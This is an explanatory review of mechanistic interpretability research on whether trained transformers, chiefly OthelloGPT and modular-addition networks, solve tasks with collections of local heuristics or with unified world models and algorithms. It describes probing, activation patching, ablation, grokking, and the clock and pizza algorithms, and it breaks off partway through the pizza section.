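# Bags of heuristics or coherent world models: how trained networks solve structured tasks

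## What is in dispute, and how researchers look inside a network

Artificial neural networks learn tasks from examples, and training rewards right answers regardless of how the network arrives at them. Researchers disagree about what training produces when a task has a strict underlying structure, as board games, arithmetic and finding a route through a city do. A network may hold a compact model of the task and compute its answers from that. Or it may hold a large collection of simple rules, each right in most of the cases where it applies, whose combined output is right nearly all the time. The two kinds of network can behave identically, so the evidence comes largely from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of networks.

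Othello is the simplest example. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose a network receives the list of moves so far and must name a legal next move. It could work out the contents of every square and check where a new disc would trap an opposing one. Or it could combine patterns that tend to go with legal moves, such as the square having an occupied neighbour, or being a corner when the game is nearly over. These patterns take little computation to check, and none of them requires knowing the whole board.

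In this debate, a heuristic is a simple rule that responds to a local pattern in the input and is usually but not always right. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, because the training pictures with rulers were more often malignant. A bag of heuristics is a large number of such rules whose separate outputs the network adds up, with no single procedure organising them. A unified algorithm is one short procedure that covers every input of a task, such as column addition with carrying, which works for any two numbers.

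A world model is an internal representation that mirrors the states and transitions of a task's environment and that the network uses to produce its output. Researchers use the term in different ways, and some have proposed stricter formal definitions. Jacob Andreas of MIT, cited by Mitchell, ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. For the solar system, the weakest model is a look-up table of memorised answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, an orrery (a mechanical model with moving parts) also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can predict what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

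A network that only memorises works like a look-up table, so it fails on any input it has not stored. Heuristics, algorithms and world models all apply to new inputs. Success on unseen examples therefore rules out pure memorising, but it does not show which of the other three the network uses.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this dispute are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary: words or pieces of words in a language model, moves in an Othello network. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the running vector at each position, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes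 to. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the two parts of layer $k$ add. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can take it apart and measure what each component put in.

Attention moves information between positions. In an Othello network, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer) can carry the fact that someone has played A4 to the position where the network predicts the next move. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons fires when the stream matches a particular pattern closely enough, and writes back a fixed vector scaled by the strength of the match. A neuron is therefore well suited to implementing a rule of the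 form "if this pattern, then that", and much of the dispute is about what single neurons do. At the end, the network converts the last vector into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability for that token.

Superposition complicates every attempt to read these vectors. A network in superposition stores more features than its stream has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, if three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, switching one on at strength 1 produces a false reading of −0.5 on each of the other two. Barez and colleagues give superposition as one reason a single neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. This makes it risky to name a neuron after the first pattern that activates it. Superposition concerns only how features are stored, so finding it does not show whether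 one procedure or many separate rules put them there.

### Tools for reading and changing a network

A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to read a given fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. For Othello, a probe might use the residual stream after layer 6 to predict whether square E6 is empty, black or white. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this among the method's main limitations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates the limitation with an experiment in which a probe recovered a property well above chance, although the researchers had distributed that property through the data as random noise unrelated to the network's task.

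Nonlinear probes carry an extra risk, because a flexible probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, gives the extreme case of a probe so powerful that it extracts the list of moves and computes the board from scratch. Researchers guard against this by running the same probe on an untrained network, or on random labels, and comparing the results. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen point in the network.

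The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own output stage to a middle layer to show what the network would output if it stopped there, for instance which Othello moves already score highest after layer 3. But it can only show tokens in the output vocabulary. An Othello network has a token for each move but none for "E6 is white", so the lens cannot show the state of the board.

Both of these methods only read a network's activations, whereas activation patching changes them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with its saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation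 carries information about the landmark. A patching result applies only to what differs between the two prompts. Both of these prompts are English sentences about a location, so the test cannot find the parts of the network that handle English or locations.

When patching leaves the output unchanged, the patched location may still hold relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere. A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how that inference can fail. If a component gives the right output only when A and B are both correct, correcting only one of them changes nothing, even though the circuit needs both.

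In ablation, researchers switch off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average, then measure how much the model's performance drops. This can understate the component's importance, because other components may compensate for its loss. When a language model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads supply the name Mary. If researchers ablate one of these heads, backup heads partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup heads restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

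Steering adds a chosen vector to a network's activations to change its output in a predicted way. For example, steering along a single direction in the residual stream can make a chatbot more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that even when this works, the direction may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### OthelloGPT

The dispute took its present form in 2022, when Li, Hopkins and colleagues asked in *Emergent World Representations* whether a network trained only on sequences memorises surface statistics or represents the process that generates them. They trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares start full). Nothing in the input indicated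 that the squares form a grid, that discs have colours or that moves flip them.

On games outside the training set, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93.29 per cent before training. To test for memorising, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5. This is one of the four possible first moves, so leaving it out removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02 per cent. Memorised sequences cannot explain that result, but local rules could, because they also apply to new games.

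A linear probe trained to classify each square as black, white or empty was wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer, only somewhat better than the 27 to 29 per cent error it had on an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7 per cent, but never got below 25 per cent on an untrained network. The trained network therefore encoded the board, apparently in a form that no linear probe could read.

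To test whether the network used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed that representation mid-computation. They picked one square, adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output showed a different disc there, and let the network finish computing. Then they compared its highest-scoring moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves omitted. Errors averaged 2.68 per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because such boards could not have appeared in training.

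Nanda distrusted such complicated methods because he expected simpler tools to be able to find and change the board state if the activations really represented it. While looking at individual neurons, he found one in layer 5 that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse colours on even moves. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, and it encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player whose turn it is. This also explains why the earlier linear probes failed. The direction that means "black" on one move means "white" on the next, so the two halves of the data cancel out when a probe looks for a fixed colour.

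The systematic version followed in Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and empty reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in the best layer, where linear probes for black and white had stalled at 75. Editing became a matter of adding one vector per layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $p$ is the probe's direction for, say, "this square is mine", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 with no edit. The probes also detected which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting that direction changed the predicted moves too, but left more errors (0.49 against 1.69). Flipped discs reflect how one board changes into the next, so this result suggests that the network represents the game's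 transitions as well as its states, which is relevant to whether it has a "world model".

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout, with very similar features.

### Why a board does not settle the question

These experiments show that OthelloGPT's activations encode the board and that later layers use it. They do not show how the network computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board, because probes only read the computed board and edits only replace it. The network could compute the board with one compact algorithm or with hundreds of local rules that each nudge a few squares towards "mine" or "yours". Later work did find neurons in OthelloGPT that act like such rules.

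A person would replay the game and update the board after each move, but the network cannot do this. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot feed its finished board back in as the starting point for the next move, and that replaying a full game this way would take about 60 layers. OthelloGPT has only eight, so it must work largely in parallel.

They also found signs that the network does not predict moves from its board representation alone. They applied the probes and the output stage at each layer to see whether the board or the legal moves came out right first. From about move 30, the moves often came first, even when the comparison counted only the squares that make a move legal. In those same positions, though, editing the board still controlled the predictions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. They guessed that several circuits run in parallel, including simpler ones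 for endgames that do not need the complete board.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares what researchers recover from language models, including the Othello board, to the blind men's descriptions of an elephant, which are fragments that don't fit together into a whole. This comparison is wrong for OthelloGPT's board, because probes recover nearly every square, but it may well be right for the computation that produces the board.

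Researchers have taken three positions on that computation and on networks trained for other structured tasks. Some hold that these networks work mainly by adding up many local rules, and that a probe recovers an accurate board from the sum. Others hold that training can produce a coherent model or a single general procedure that also works on inputs unlike the training data. A third group doubts that heuristics and world models are distinct, arguing that a world model inside a network may just be a set of heuristics organised well enough to be consistent with one another.

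## The case that networks collect local rules: legal moves in Othello

The most detailed evidence that a network can work by adding up local rules comes from OthelloGPT. In the summer of 2024, four researchers in Nanda's training programme tried to work out how the network derives the board from a list of moves, and the legal moves from the board. Their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics for both steps. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes their description of this as "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board". Their report was interim, and they could not rule out that the network had also learned a succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

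### The legality rule and its patterns

Othello's legality rule fits on one line. Let $s$ be an empty square, and let $s + kd$ be the square $k$ steps away from it in direction $d$, one of the eight directions on the board. A player may place a disc on $s$ when some direction $d$ and some $k \ge 1$ satisfy

$$s+d,\ \dots,\ s+kd \ \text{ all yours}, \qquad s+(k+1)d \ \text{ mine}$$

One move can trap discs in several lines at once, and all of them flip. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

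The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on E4 and D5. Suppose Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White can now play C4, because D4 is black and E4, the next square in the row, is white. C4 was illegal for Black one move earlier, although it touched two occupied squares.

The 2024 group called a configuration like "C4 empty, D4 yours, E4 mine" a board pattern. Each pattern is enough on its own to make one move legal. If there are $n$ squares beyond $s$ in some direction, that direction has $n-1$ patterns, since the trapped line can be anything from one disc to $n-1$ discs long. A corner has seven squares beyond it in three directions, so it has 18 patterns. Adding up all 64 squares gives 1,036, which is the group's figure. (It includes 76 patterns for the four central squares, where nobody can ever play.)

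To find legal moves in Othello, a programmer would write one loop that checks every direction from each empty square. Researchers looked for signs of a similarly uniform procedure in the network and mostly found rules for particular squares.

### From a list of moves to a board

The network can easily compute whether a square is empty, because a square is full once its move has appeared in the list. For each square, the group found a first-layer neuron that responds when a player has just moved there. Attention heads bring in the earlier moves, with one head carrying the previous move and another carrying the move before that. The group confirmed this circuit on 50 games but did not check whether the network also uses other mechanisms.

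Colours are harder, because a move can flip discs that players placed long before. The group traced one rule for colours in full. Neuron 421 of layer 1 (researchers number the layers from 0) fires when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then pushes the network's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", the colour of the player who has just moved. This rule is useful because D4 is full from the start of the game, so there is a good chance that the new disc on A4 trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against it. If it did, B4, C4 and D4 now all belong to the player who moved.

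The check on B4 works by double negation. Neuron 377 of layer 0 suppresses the rule neuron, and three attention heads switch neuron 377 off if B4 comes before A4 in the list of moves.

The rule misfires when the move traps discs along a different line. Suppose Black plays A4 and traps white discs on a diagonal, while B4, C4, D4 and E4 are all white and F4 is empty. No disc in that row changes colour, but the neuron fires anyway and pushes three of the white discs towards black. In cases like this, later layers correct the error, so the network takes longer to arrive at the right colours. The rule also doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, whereas a general procedure for flipping discs would.

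The group also applied a linear probe at every layer to follow the network's estimate of each square. Between layers 0 and 4, the estimates often rose and then fell, in many games and at all stages of play. One would expect this if many fallible rules each contributed to the estimate. But the group had trained the probe only at layer 6, and they acknowledged that a separate probe for each layer might have given different results. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) offers another explanation for such changes. It compares the residual stream to scratch paper, on which several layers gradually build a world model while other layers already use the unfinished version. Shifting estimates fit both explanations, so they are weak evidence for either.

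The rules cannot be too crude. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) built a baseline that records which player placed each disc but never flips any. It labels about 81 per cent of squares correctly, while the linear probe for "mine", "yours" and empty gets 99 per cent right. OthelloGPT therefore computes the effects of flips, and whatever rules it uses must correct one another well enough to get nearly every disc right.

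### From a board to legal moves

Using the logit lens, the group found that the scores of legal moves rose gradually over the layers while those of illegal moves fell. Illegal squares next to a disc scored higher than other illegal squares. The group suspected that the network was using a heuristic that favours squares with an occupied neighbour. Every legal move has one, but most squares that have one are not legal moves.

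Their main result concerns neurons that detect board patterns. They treated each MLP neuron as a classifier that says "yes" when its activation passes a threshold, and scored it by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the neuron's firings in which one of its patterns is on the board, and the recall $R$ is the share of boards with such a pattern on which it fires. Over 60,000 board states, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for some set of patterns that all make the same move legal. Neurons of this kind in layers 4, 5 and 6 cover 75.2 per cent of all patterns, and with the threshold lowered to 0.9 the coverage is 90.6 per cent. If those percentages are shares of all 1,036 patterns, the coverage of patterns that can actually occur is higher still, about 81 and 98 per cent.

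These neurons implement separate rules, but the rules are hardly heuristics if a heuristic is only usually right. Each pattern is enough to make a move legal in Othello, so a neuron that detects it almost without error implements a nearly exact part of the legality rule for one square. The A4 neuron in layer 1 is less reliable. The evidence for fallible rules is therefore mostly about how the network computes the board, and the group had worked out only one colour rule in detail for that computation.

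Ablating pattern neurons had small effects. In layers 3 to 6, switching one off lowered the probability of the move it supports by 1.5 per cent on average and changed the probability of other moves by 0.03 per cent. The effect is specific to the right move, which is evidence for the group's interpretation of these neurons. It may be small because several neurons can support the same move, but the result doesn't show that pattern neurons produce most of the prediction.

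In layer 7, the last layer, ablation instead raised the probability of the move by 15 per cent on average, so the pattern neurons there suppress legal moves. The group explains this by the training games, which consist of random legal moves, so the ideal output gives every legal move the same probability. A move that is legal along three lines might otherwise score higher than a move that is legal along one, and suppression in the last layer could even out the scores.

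Other neurons, such as neuron 18 of layer 0, respond mainly to how far the game has gone, whatever the moves were. The group called these clock neurons and guessed that they raise or lower the scores of moves that are more common at certain stages. For instance, discs spread outwards from the centre, so nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves, and corners and edges are more often legal late in the game. The group had not worked out how the network uses these neurons.

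The group suggested that a bag of heuristics could also explain why OthelloGPT makes mistakes. Only 0.01 per cent of its top choices are illegal, but a simple program that applied the rules would never make an illegal move. In *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), OthelloGPT generated 1,000 games by drawing each move at random from its own probabilities, and 885 of them were entirely legal. That is roughly one illegal move in 500. But a transformer's output stage gives every token some probability, so even a network with an exact algorithm would occasionally produce an illegal move under this procedure. Errors would be better evidence if they clustered in positions where a known rule gives the wrong answer, and the 2024 group proposed testing this.

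The group saw no sharp boundary between computing the board and choosing moves, since some legal moves already scored well in very early layers. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) found a clearer division in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*. They trained a similar network and tried to edit its internal representation of the board at every depth. Edits worked best after the fourth and fifth of its eight layers and failed from the sixth onwards. They concluded that the network compresses the game into a board about halfway through, then computes the legal moves from that board without going back to the list of moves. This counts against the view that rules of every kind are mixed together throughout the network, but the network could still use local rules both to compute the board and to find legal moves from it.

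### Extracting the rules automatically

The 2024 group planned to automate the search for rules and then rebuild OthelloGPT by hand from the rules they found. Two of them worked on a follow-up that carried out part of this plan. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree for each MLP neuron to predict its activation. Each tree used up to four successive yes-or-no tests on the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each path to a high activation gives a readable rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (squares are numbered from 0).

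In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Layers 5 and 6 had the most such neurons. The remaining neurons may do something less rule-like, or their rules may be too long for the trees to capture. A pattern with three trapped discs involves five squares, but a tree's four questions can cover only four.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with their trees, leaving out layer 7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the same neurons caused a sharp drop in accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the earlier ablations of single neurons because it shows that the extracted rules can replace the neurons.

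Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules are specific. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it a legal move, switched off the neurons for one and left the other as a control. Outside the sixteen central squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions that relied on the targeted pattern, against 8 per cent of those that relied on the control. So the neurons behave as their trees predict, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the targeted positions. The researchers inferred that OthelloGPT has other ways of predicting legal moves, which their method misses.

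Their trees also reveal little about how the network computes the board, because the trees receive the true board as an input. Simple rules explained fewer neurons in the early layers, where this computation happens. One reason might be superposition, which can spread a simple rule over many neurons. In a master's thesis on 6×6 Othello, Zhang (2026) replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, which are trained to do the same job using features of which only a few are active at once. In the first layer, decision trees matched 58.1 per cent of these features with an F1 above 0.99. This suggests that simple rules can be common in an early layer, though Zhang studied a different network, trained on a smaller board.

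Another result from Singh and colleagues limits how loosely organised the rules can be. They removed the directions that a probe uses to read the board after layer 5, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe performed no better than chance. The rules therefore all write to one shared board rather than using separate partial boards, at least as far as a linear probe can detect.

### What eight layers allow

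OthelloGPT may not be able to do much better, because eight layers are too few to replay a game move by move. To compute which discs a move flips, the network needs their colours before the move, which depend on earlier flips. A transformer can use what it computed for earlier moves, but each layer can read only what the layers below it produced for those moves. If the board becomes final at layer 5, the network can use it for later moves only from layer 6 on, when the boards for those moves are already complete. A separate component that calculates flips is therefore impossible, because it would need its own past results as input.

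Any results the network reuses from earlier positions must be only partly computed. A natural partial result is a guess, based on a few local rules, that a square is probably the opponent's. Other designs are conceivable, such as finishing the upper half of the board before the lower half, but that would leave capacity unused whenever play stays in one half. A general check for legal moves may not take less computation than local rules, since the network would have to run it for all 60 squares at once. Separate copies of one check could also look much like a collection of separate rules, which is part of the case for treating the two accounts as one.

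This seems to me the best objection to drawing broad conclusions from OthelloGPT. If local rules are close to the best that eight layers can do, finding them there is poor evidence that training favours heuristics in networks that could learn other solutions. The 2024 group had a related worry that OthelloGPT, with 25 million parameters, may have room for thousands of rules, while a smaller network might have to learn a more compact solution.

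One part of the computation looks general. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes a circuit in which the attention layers copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves, though he calls this a rough approximation. The circuit treats all squares alike, and it fits the constraint above because the copied colours can be estimates that later layers revise. Maar also proposed a theory of how the MLP layers compute which discs flip, and then disproved it. He counts this as mild evidence against the claim that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but notes that he tested only a very specific set of rules. The successful replacements by Singh and colleagues are stronger evidence for the claim, at least for layers 5 and 6. The most likely explanation of how the network computes the board is a mixture of general copying and local corrections.

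### Do local rules explain brittleness?

Mitchell was unimpressed by the nonlinear probes, but the linear ones changed her mind, especially after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. She accepts that OthelloGPT encodes the board and uses that encoding, but she doubts that it is the sort of model a person would have, which is abstract and makes questions easy to answer. If the 2024 group is right, she argues, the network is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well by adding circles to circles, than like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system.

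Mitchell argues that a network with many parameters can store an enormous number of specific rules, which together produce behaviour that looks as if it came from a world model. In a sufficiently novel situation, the rules no longer fit and the behaviour breaks down. Her example is Othello on a 10×10 board, which a person can adapt to at once but OthelloGPT can't easily. She thinks today's language models may be brittle for the same reason, on a much larger scale.

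The example of a larger board is not quite fair, because OthelloGPT has no tokens for the extra squares, and even a network with a perfect algorithm for the 8×8 game would fail. The fact that the A4 rule does not carry over to other parts of the same board is better evidence that the network collects local rules.

Evidence on unfamiliar games is mixed. The edits by Li and colleagues worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network seems robust. But local rules can also work on such boards if the individual lines are ordinary, because a neuron that checks three squares in a line doesn't respond to the rest of the board.

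Training data matters too. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, tested a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. It sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games, which include far more varied positions, did not have the first fault. This supports Mitchell's link between narrow experience and brittleness, but doesn't show that local rules cause the brittleness.

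*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines models trained further on new tasks, such as predicting the board from a sequence of Othello moves. The results suggest that models tend to group together different boards that allow the same next moves, which may be what a network learns in place of the true board. This grouping does not harm next-move prediction, but a new task that depends on the whole board would reveal that the model fails to distinguish those boards.

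Mitchell guesses that people form abstract models because their limited memory, processing speed and energy leave no room for huge collections of rules, and she proposes constraining machines in similar ways. Brodjian and colleagues tested a related idea by changing the game while keeping the network the same size. In standard Othello, a move flips 2.2 discs on average. In one variant, players may place a disc next to any of their own, and a move flips an average of only 0.27. Two other variants have no flips.

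Brodjian and colleagues used a linear probe to edit each network's internal board, then scored the edits from −1 (predictions still match the old board) to +1 (predictions match the new one). The score was 0.82 for standard Othello and 0.35 for the variant with rare flips. Without flips, it was −0.23 under the looser placement rule and −0.95 under the standard one, where a disc's square determines its colour. Probes could read the board in all four games, but these edits worked reliably only in standard Othello. The researchers suggest that when rules are complex, few summaries of a game are simpler than the board and predict legal moves equally well.

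## The case that networks learn unified models and algorithms

Even if OthelloGPT computes its board with local rules, those rules write to one shared board, and its move predictions depend on it. Researchers who believe that networks learn coherent models build on results like this one. To argue from such results they need a definition of a world model strict enough for a network to fail. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose one in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*

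### A definition that a network can fail

They split a network at some layer. The first part, $f_1$, turns the input into activations, and the second part, $f_2$, turns those activations into the output. Let $w$ be a state of the world and $\alpha(w)$ the input that the network receives about it. The activations contain a world model if there is a simplified description of the world, $\varphi(w)$, and a way $g$ of reading it from the activations, such that

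$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In Othello, $w$ is a game, $\alpha(w)$ is its list of moves, $\varphi(w)$ is the contents of the 64 squares, and $g$ is a linear probe. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ have to be simple, because otherwise one could define $\varphi$ as whatever $g$ outputs, and any activations would count as a model of something.

Some cases would still pass trivially, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not show that the map was learned in this sense. It is "emergent" only if no simple function can read it from the output. This excludes, for example, a network's representation of whether a review is positive when the network was trained to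 make that judgement.

The network must also use the model. The strongest version of this condition is causal completeness, which requires that the model alone determines the output:

$$f_2(z) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

for some function $\varphi_2$ and all activations $z$. A weaker version asks only that the model determine some aspect of the output. For example, researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained on Amazon reviews. Fixing its value made the network write positive or negative text, but the neuron did not determine the next character.

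OthelloGPT's board representation does well on these conditions. Linear probes fail to recover the board from an untrained network, different boards can allow the same moves, and editing the representation changes the network's predictions. The representation is probably not causally complete, because the network sometimes computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board.

The definition covers only states, so a network can satisfy it without being able to simulate what a move would do. Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network may combine a world model with "miscellaneous heuristics". They think many networks may do this, and give OthelloGPT as an example. The definition also doesn't restrict how $f_1$ computes the model, so to argue that networks learn unified algorithms, researchers need a network whose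 whole computation they can follow.

### Modular addition, step by step

The clearest example is a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 + 6 is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They then worked out the network's algorithm from its weights and activations.

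The network treats numbers as angles. Let $p$ be the modulus and $k$ a whole number, called the frequency. The number $a$ sits on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/p$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Numbers that differ by $p$ land on the same point, so adding angles takes care of the wrapping. But the network has coordinates and not angles, so it needs the angle-addition formulas. With $\theta = 2\pi k/p$, these are

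$$\cos\theta(a+b) = \cos\theta a\,\cos\theta b - \sin\theta a\,\sin\theta b$$
$$\sin\theta(a+b) = \sin\theta a\,\cos\theta b + \cos\theta a\,\sin\theta b$$

The attention and MLP layers compute these values approximately. The output stage then compares the result with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos\theta(a+b-c) = \cos\theta(a+b)\,\cos\theta c + \sin\theta(a+b)\,\sin\theta c$$

For a given $c$, the terms $\cos\theta c$ and $\sin\theta c$ are constants, so this step is just a weighted sum. The result is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the others. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results. Leaving aside the weight of each frequency,

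$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7 with $k=1$. One step round the circle is 51.4 degrees, so 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 has (0.62, −0.78). The formulas give a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and a sine of (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. Those are the coordinates of 2. The scores of the candidate answers are:

| Candidate answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
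| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

At any single frequency, some wrong answers score fairly close to the right one. Which wrong answers come close varies with the frequency, so adding the scores across frequencies separates the right answer clearly. This matters more for larger moduli. Modulo 113 with $k=1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. The network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, an answer off by one would score about −2, against 5 for the correct one.

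Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. A single formula, the sum of cosines, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this sum even reduced the loss, the error measure that training minimises, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. In OthelloGPT, by contrast, moves often kept much of their probability after researchers switched off the neurons that were supposed to support them.

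This is excellent evidence for a unified algorithm but poor evidence for an emergent world model. The network represents the sum, which is also what it has to output, so a linear function of the logits can recover it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that a network of this type might contain a causally complete model, but that is a separate condition.

### Grokking

The network did not use this algorithm from the start. It soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on those pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this jump grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

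Nanda and colleagues identified the frequencies the finished network used, then looked for them in earlier versions. They measured how well each version did with only those frequencies, which tracks the general algorithm, and how well it did on the training data without them, which tracks memorising. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, performance with only the key frequencies began to improve, and the network came to depend on those frequencies even for examples it had already memorised, but its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance on unseen pairs jumped after that, while the network was losing what it had memorised.

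The general circuit therefore formed well before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised solution, which adds noise to the output and hides the general solution until the noise is gone.

Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, leads these networks to the compact, general circuit. That circuit needs less total weight than memorising thousands of answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay. How a network solves the task therefore depends on its training as well as on the task.

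Beckmann and Queloz see grokking as a case of what they call principled understanding, in which a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They argue that this is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only match surface statistics. But heuristics also generalise, so grokking alone doesn't show that algorithms beat them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that memorising and generalising circuits are the only two kinds that matter for the loss in modular addition. If so, a bag of heuristics was never a serious alternative on this task.

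### One algorithm or several?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm described above. When they fixed the attention layer to give every position equal weight, the network used a different method, which they called the "pizza".

The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

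$$\cos\frac{\theta(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\theta(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

It lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of this line gives half of the summed angle. The first factor can be negative, so the midpoint may fall on either side of the centre, and each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc. Absolute values remove the difference between the two sides and double the angle, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. MLP neurons can compute absolute values easily, while the clock has to multiply. The pizza's logits are

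$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\theta(a+b-c)$$

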